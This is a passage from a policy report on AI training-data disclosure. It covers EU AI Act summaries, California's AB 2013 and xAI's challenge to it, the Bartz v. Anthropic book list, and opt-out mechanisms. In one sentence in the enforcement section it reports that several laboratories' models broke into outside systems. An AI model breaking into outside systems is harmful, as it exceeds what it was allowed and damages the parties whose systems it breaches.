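OpenAI's form omits the version of Common Crawl the company used. Common Crawl publishes a separate release for each crawl, and the Olmo 3 team used 104 of them. Anyone who knows the release can look up which pages it contains. A website's owner would therefore learn more from a single line of release names than from the rest of the form, and that line would not reveal how OpenAI filtered the pages afterwards.

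OpenAI's competitors do much the same. When enforcement began, no developer had named the websites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the domains it had scraped. Mistral did not name its crawler, so site owners could not block it. Google described whole families of models in one document, even though it trained them in significantly different ways.

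The summaries are also hard to find. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, found several only by working backwards from an academic survey and model cards, because nobody keeps a register. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries in one place. If the Office also gave each version of a summary its own DOI, an auditor could cite what a developer had declared on a given date. The current form has room for links to earlier versions, but the developer keeps those versions as well.

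### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The Office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a form is false may provide better evidence than outsiders can work out from the model.

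More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests went to developers who had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name the companies. A developer who ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined for ignoring the second.

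Other requests concerned the security of the most advanced models, after several laboratories' models broke into outside systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described those incidents, not the data summaries, as the first test of the new rules. At the start of December, the AI Accountability Lab said the Office was still investigating the summaries.

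### California's AB 2013 and the xAI case

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics. These include where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when and how the developer collected and cleaned it. The law applies to models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, and exempts some systems for security, aviation and defence.

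California's AB 2013 has no equivalent of the EU's list of domains. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator might learn a source and a collection period from a summary, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI states only that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" as well as public domain material, and Anthropic's statement is similar. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, suggests that the companies wrote these disclosures to satisfy the statute without revealing details of any dataset.

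xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on 29 December 2025 to block the law. It argues that the state is taking its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compelling it to speak, in breach of the First. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed. California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, since it requires facts that help consumers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, and the court had not published a decision ten days later.

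The appeal concerns only whether California may enforce the law against xAI while the case continues. But if the judges decide that requiring even a high-level summary probably compels speech unlawfully, a state would find it hard to require a list of domains or hashes.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: a list built from identifiers

A lawsuit has produced a much more precise list than either law. Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Before the authors could sue on behalf of others, the court had to define which books the case covered. Under Alsup's definition, a book had to meet three conditions:

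1. It was in the copies of Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror that Anthropic had downloaded.
2. It had an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number.
3. Its owner had registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The pirate libraries' catalogues linked each file to a book's number, and the registration linked the book to an owner who could claim. Early registration matters because US law otherwise bars statutory damages, the fixed sums that a court can award without proof of loss. Alsup left out a third pirate collection, Books3, which carried a baseless MIT licence, largely because its files had too little metadata to identify the books reliably.

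Anthropic settled the lawsuit for $1.5 billion. The final list, which authors could search online, had 482,460 books, or about $3,100 for each before legal fees. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, so only about one in fifteen led to a payment. Many of the others were duplicates, but books without an identifying number or a timely US registration were also excluded. The Harbour Speech Corpus could not have qualified, because it has a DOI but no ISBN, and the phonetics group had no reason to register it with the US Copyright Office.

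The list records the books Anthropic acquired, so an author cannot tell from it whether a particular model was trained on a listed book. It covers acquisition because that was the wrong at issue, and because acquisition left catalogues and download records that the authors' lawyers could obtain.

### Opt-outs attached to places and to works

EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and the EU's form has a field for describing that policy.

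The usual method is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Developers who sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to obeying it, along with other suitable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that rights holders widely use. The Commission's consultation on those protocols, which mentioned "C2PA TDM Assertions" by mistake, was meant to lead to an agreed list. OpenAI still names only robots.txt in its September summary.

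| | Attached to a place | Attached to a work |
|---|---|---|
| Example | robots.txt | Metadata in the file, or a registry that stores an ISCC for each work |
| Who can set it | Whoever controls the website | The rights holder |
| Copies on other sites | Not covered | Covered if the metadata survives or the codes match |
| Typical failure | The crawler has a name the owner did not list | Someone strips the metadata, or a false match blocks another work |
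| What outsiders can see | Whether a named crawler fetched a page | Whether the work is in the registry |

A photographer cannot edit the robots.txt file of a news site that shows their pictures, and a university cannot edit the hosting site's file to protect the student's copy. A registry of works would suit both better. But someone would have to check that registrants own the works, or the student could register the university's recordings. Software would also have to compare every document in a corpus with every entry, and similarity codes produce too many false matches at that scale unless the threshold is strict.

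OpenAI says its crawled data covers March 2013 to May 2026, but it announced its crawler, GPTBot, only in August 2023. Before then, site owners could not have refused GPTBot by name. The period also begins before OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else must have collected the oldest pages. OpenAI says it applies site owners' current GPTBot instructions to public web datasets where it can, which would help owners who refused later. It does not say whether it also applies them to older pages it collected itself.

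Outsiders can only partly check whether developers honor opt-outs. A site's owner can forbid a crawler to visit a page and then check the server log for visits, though a crawler can use a false name. The owner can also plant text on the forbidden page that is designed to reveal whether a model trained on it, and may later find traces of that text in the model. Neither test works for an opt-out registry, because the developer's software consults it internally. An auditor would need the date of the registry list the developer used, the matching threshold, and a record of which documents the developer removed.

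### Why developers disclose so little

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright suits have made it risky to disclose what is in a training set. US statutory damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which comes to between $362 million and $72 billion for the 482,460 books in the Bartz case. The EU fine for a vague disclosure form cannot exceed 3% of turnover, or €15 million for a small company. A developer that doubts the legality of its data may well prefer to risk the fine.

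Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding some details than others. The proportions of a training mix and the filtering rules come from expensive experiments, and competitors could copy them. The name of a public dataset reveals much less, and a Common Crawl release number reveals even less, so a company that withholds those too probably has concerns besides competition.

Orr thinks that longer lists would not be enough, because they do not show why a developer chose its data, how its crawlers decide what to collect or whether anyone could have objected. Those reasons matter for problems such as bias, but a plain list would answer many of the licensing and attribution questions in this report. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* compares the current rules to nutrition labels designed with little attention to research on which disclosures work.

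### Ways to make disclosure safer

Longpre and colleagues proposed legal protection for developers who disclose their data. A full safe harbour would be hard to justify to authors, who want the disclosure mainly so they can sue. A narrower one might bar courts from treating an accurate public list as evidence of wilfulness. Authors could still sue, but the maximum statutory damages would fall from $150,000 a work to the ordinary limit of $30,000.

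Confidential inspection already happens in lawsuits. In *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure, so the experts could not use them to show where the newspaper's articles had been in the training data. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. A hash of each file, recorded at the start, would have let the experts match the recovered files to the originals.

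Such inspection costs far more than a university or a single author could pay. A trusted auditor could do it once for everybody by holding the developer's complete list in confidence and answering questions about particular works. The AI Office can demand information but has ruled out checking individual works, so the auditor would have to be someone else. If the developer had also published a commitment to its list, it could not later show the auditor a different one.

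The answers would depend on what the list contains. In the invented example, the list would omit both the university's DOI and the hashes of its original recordings. A developer can easily record both while assembling the data, but neither the EU nor California requires it.
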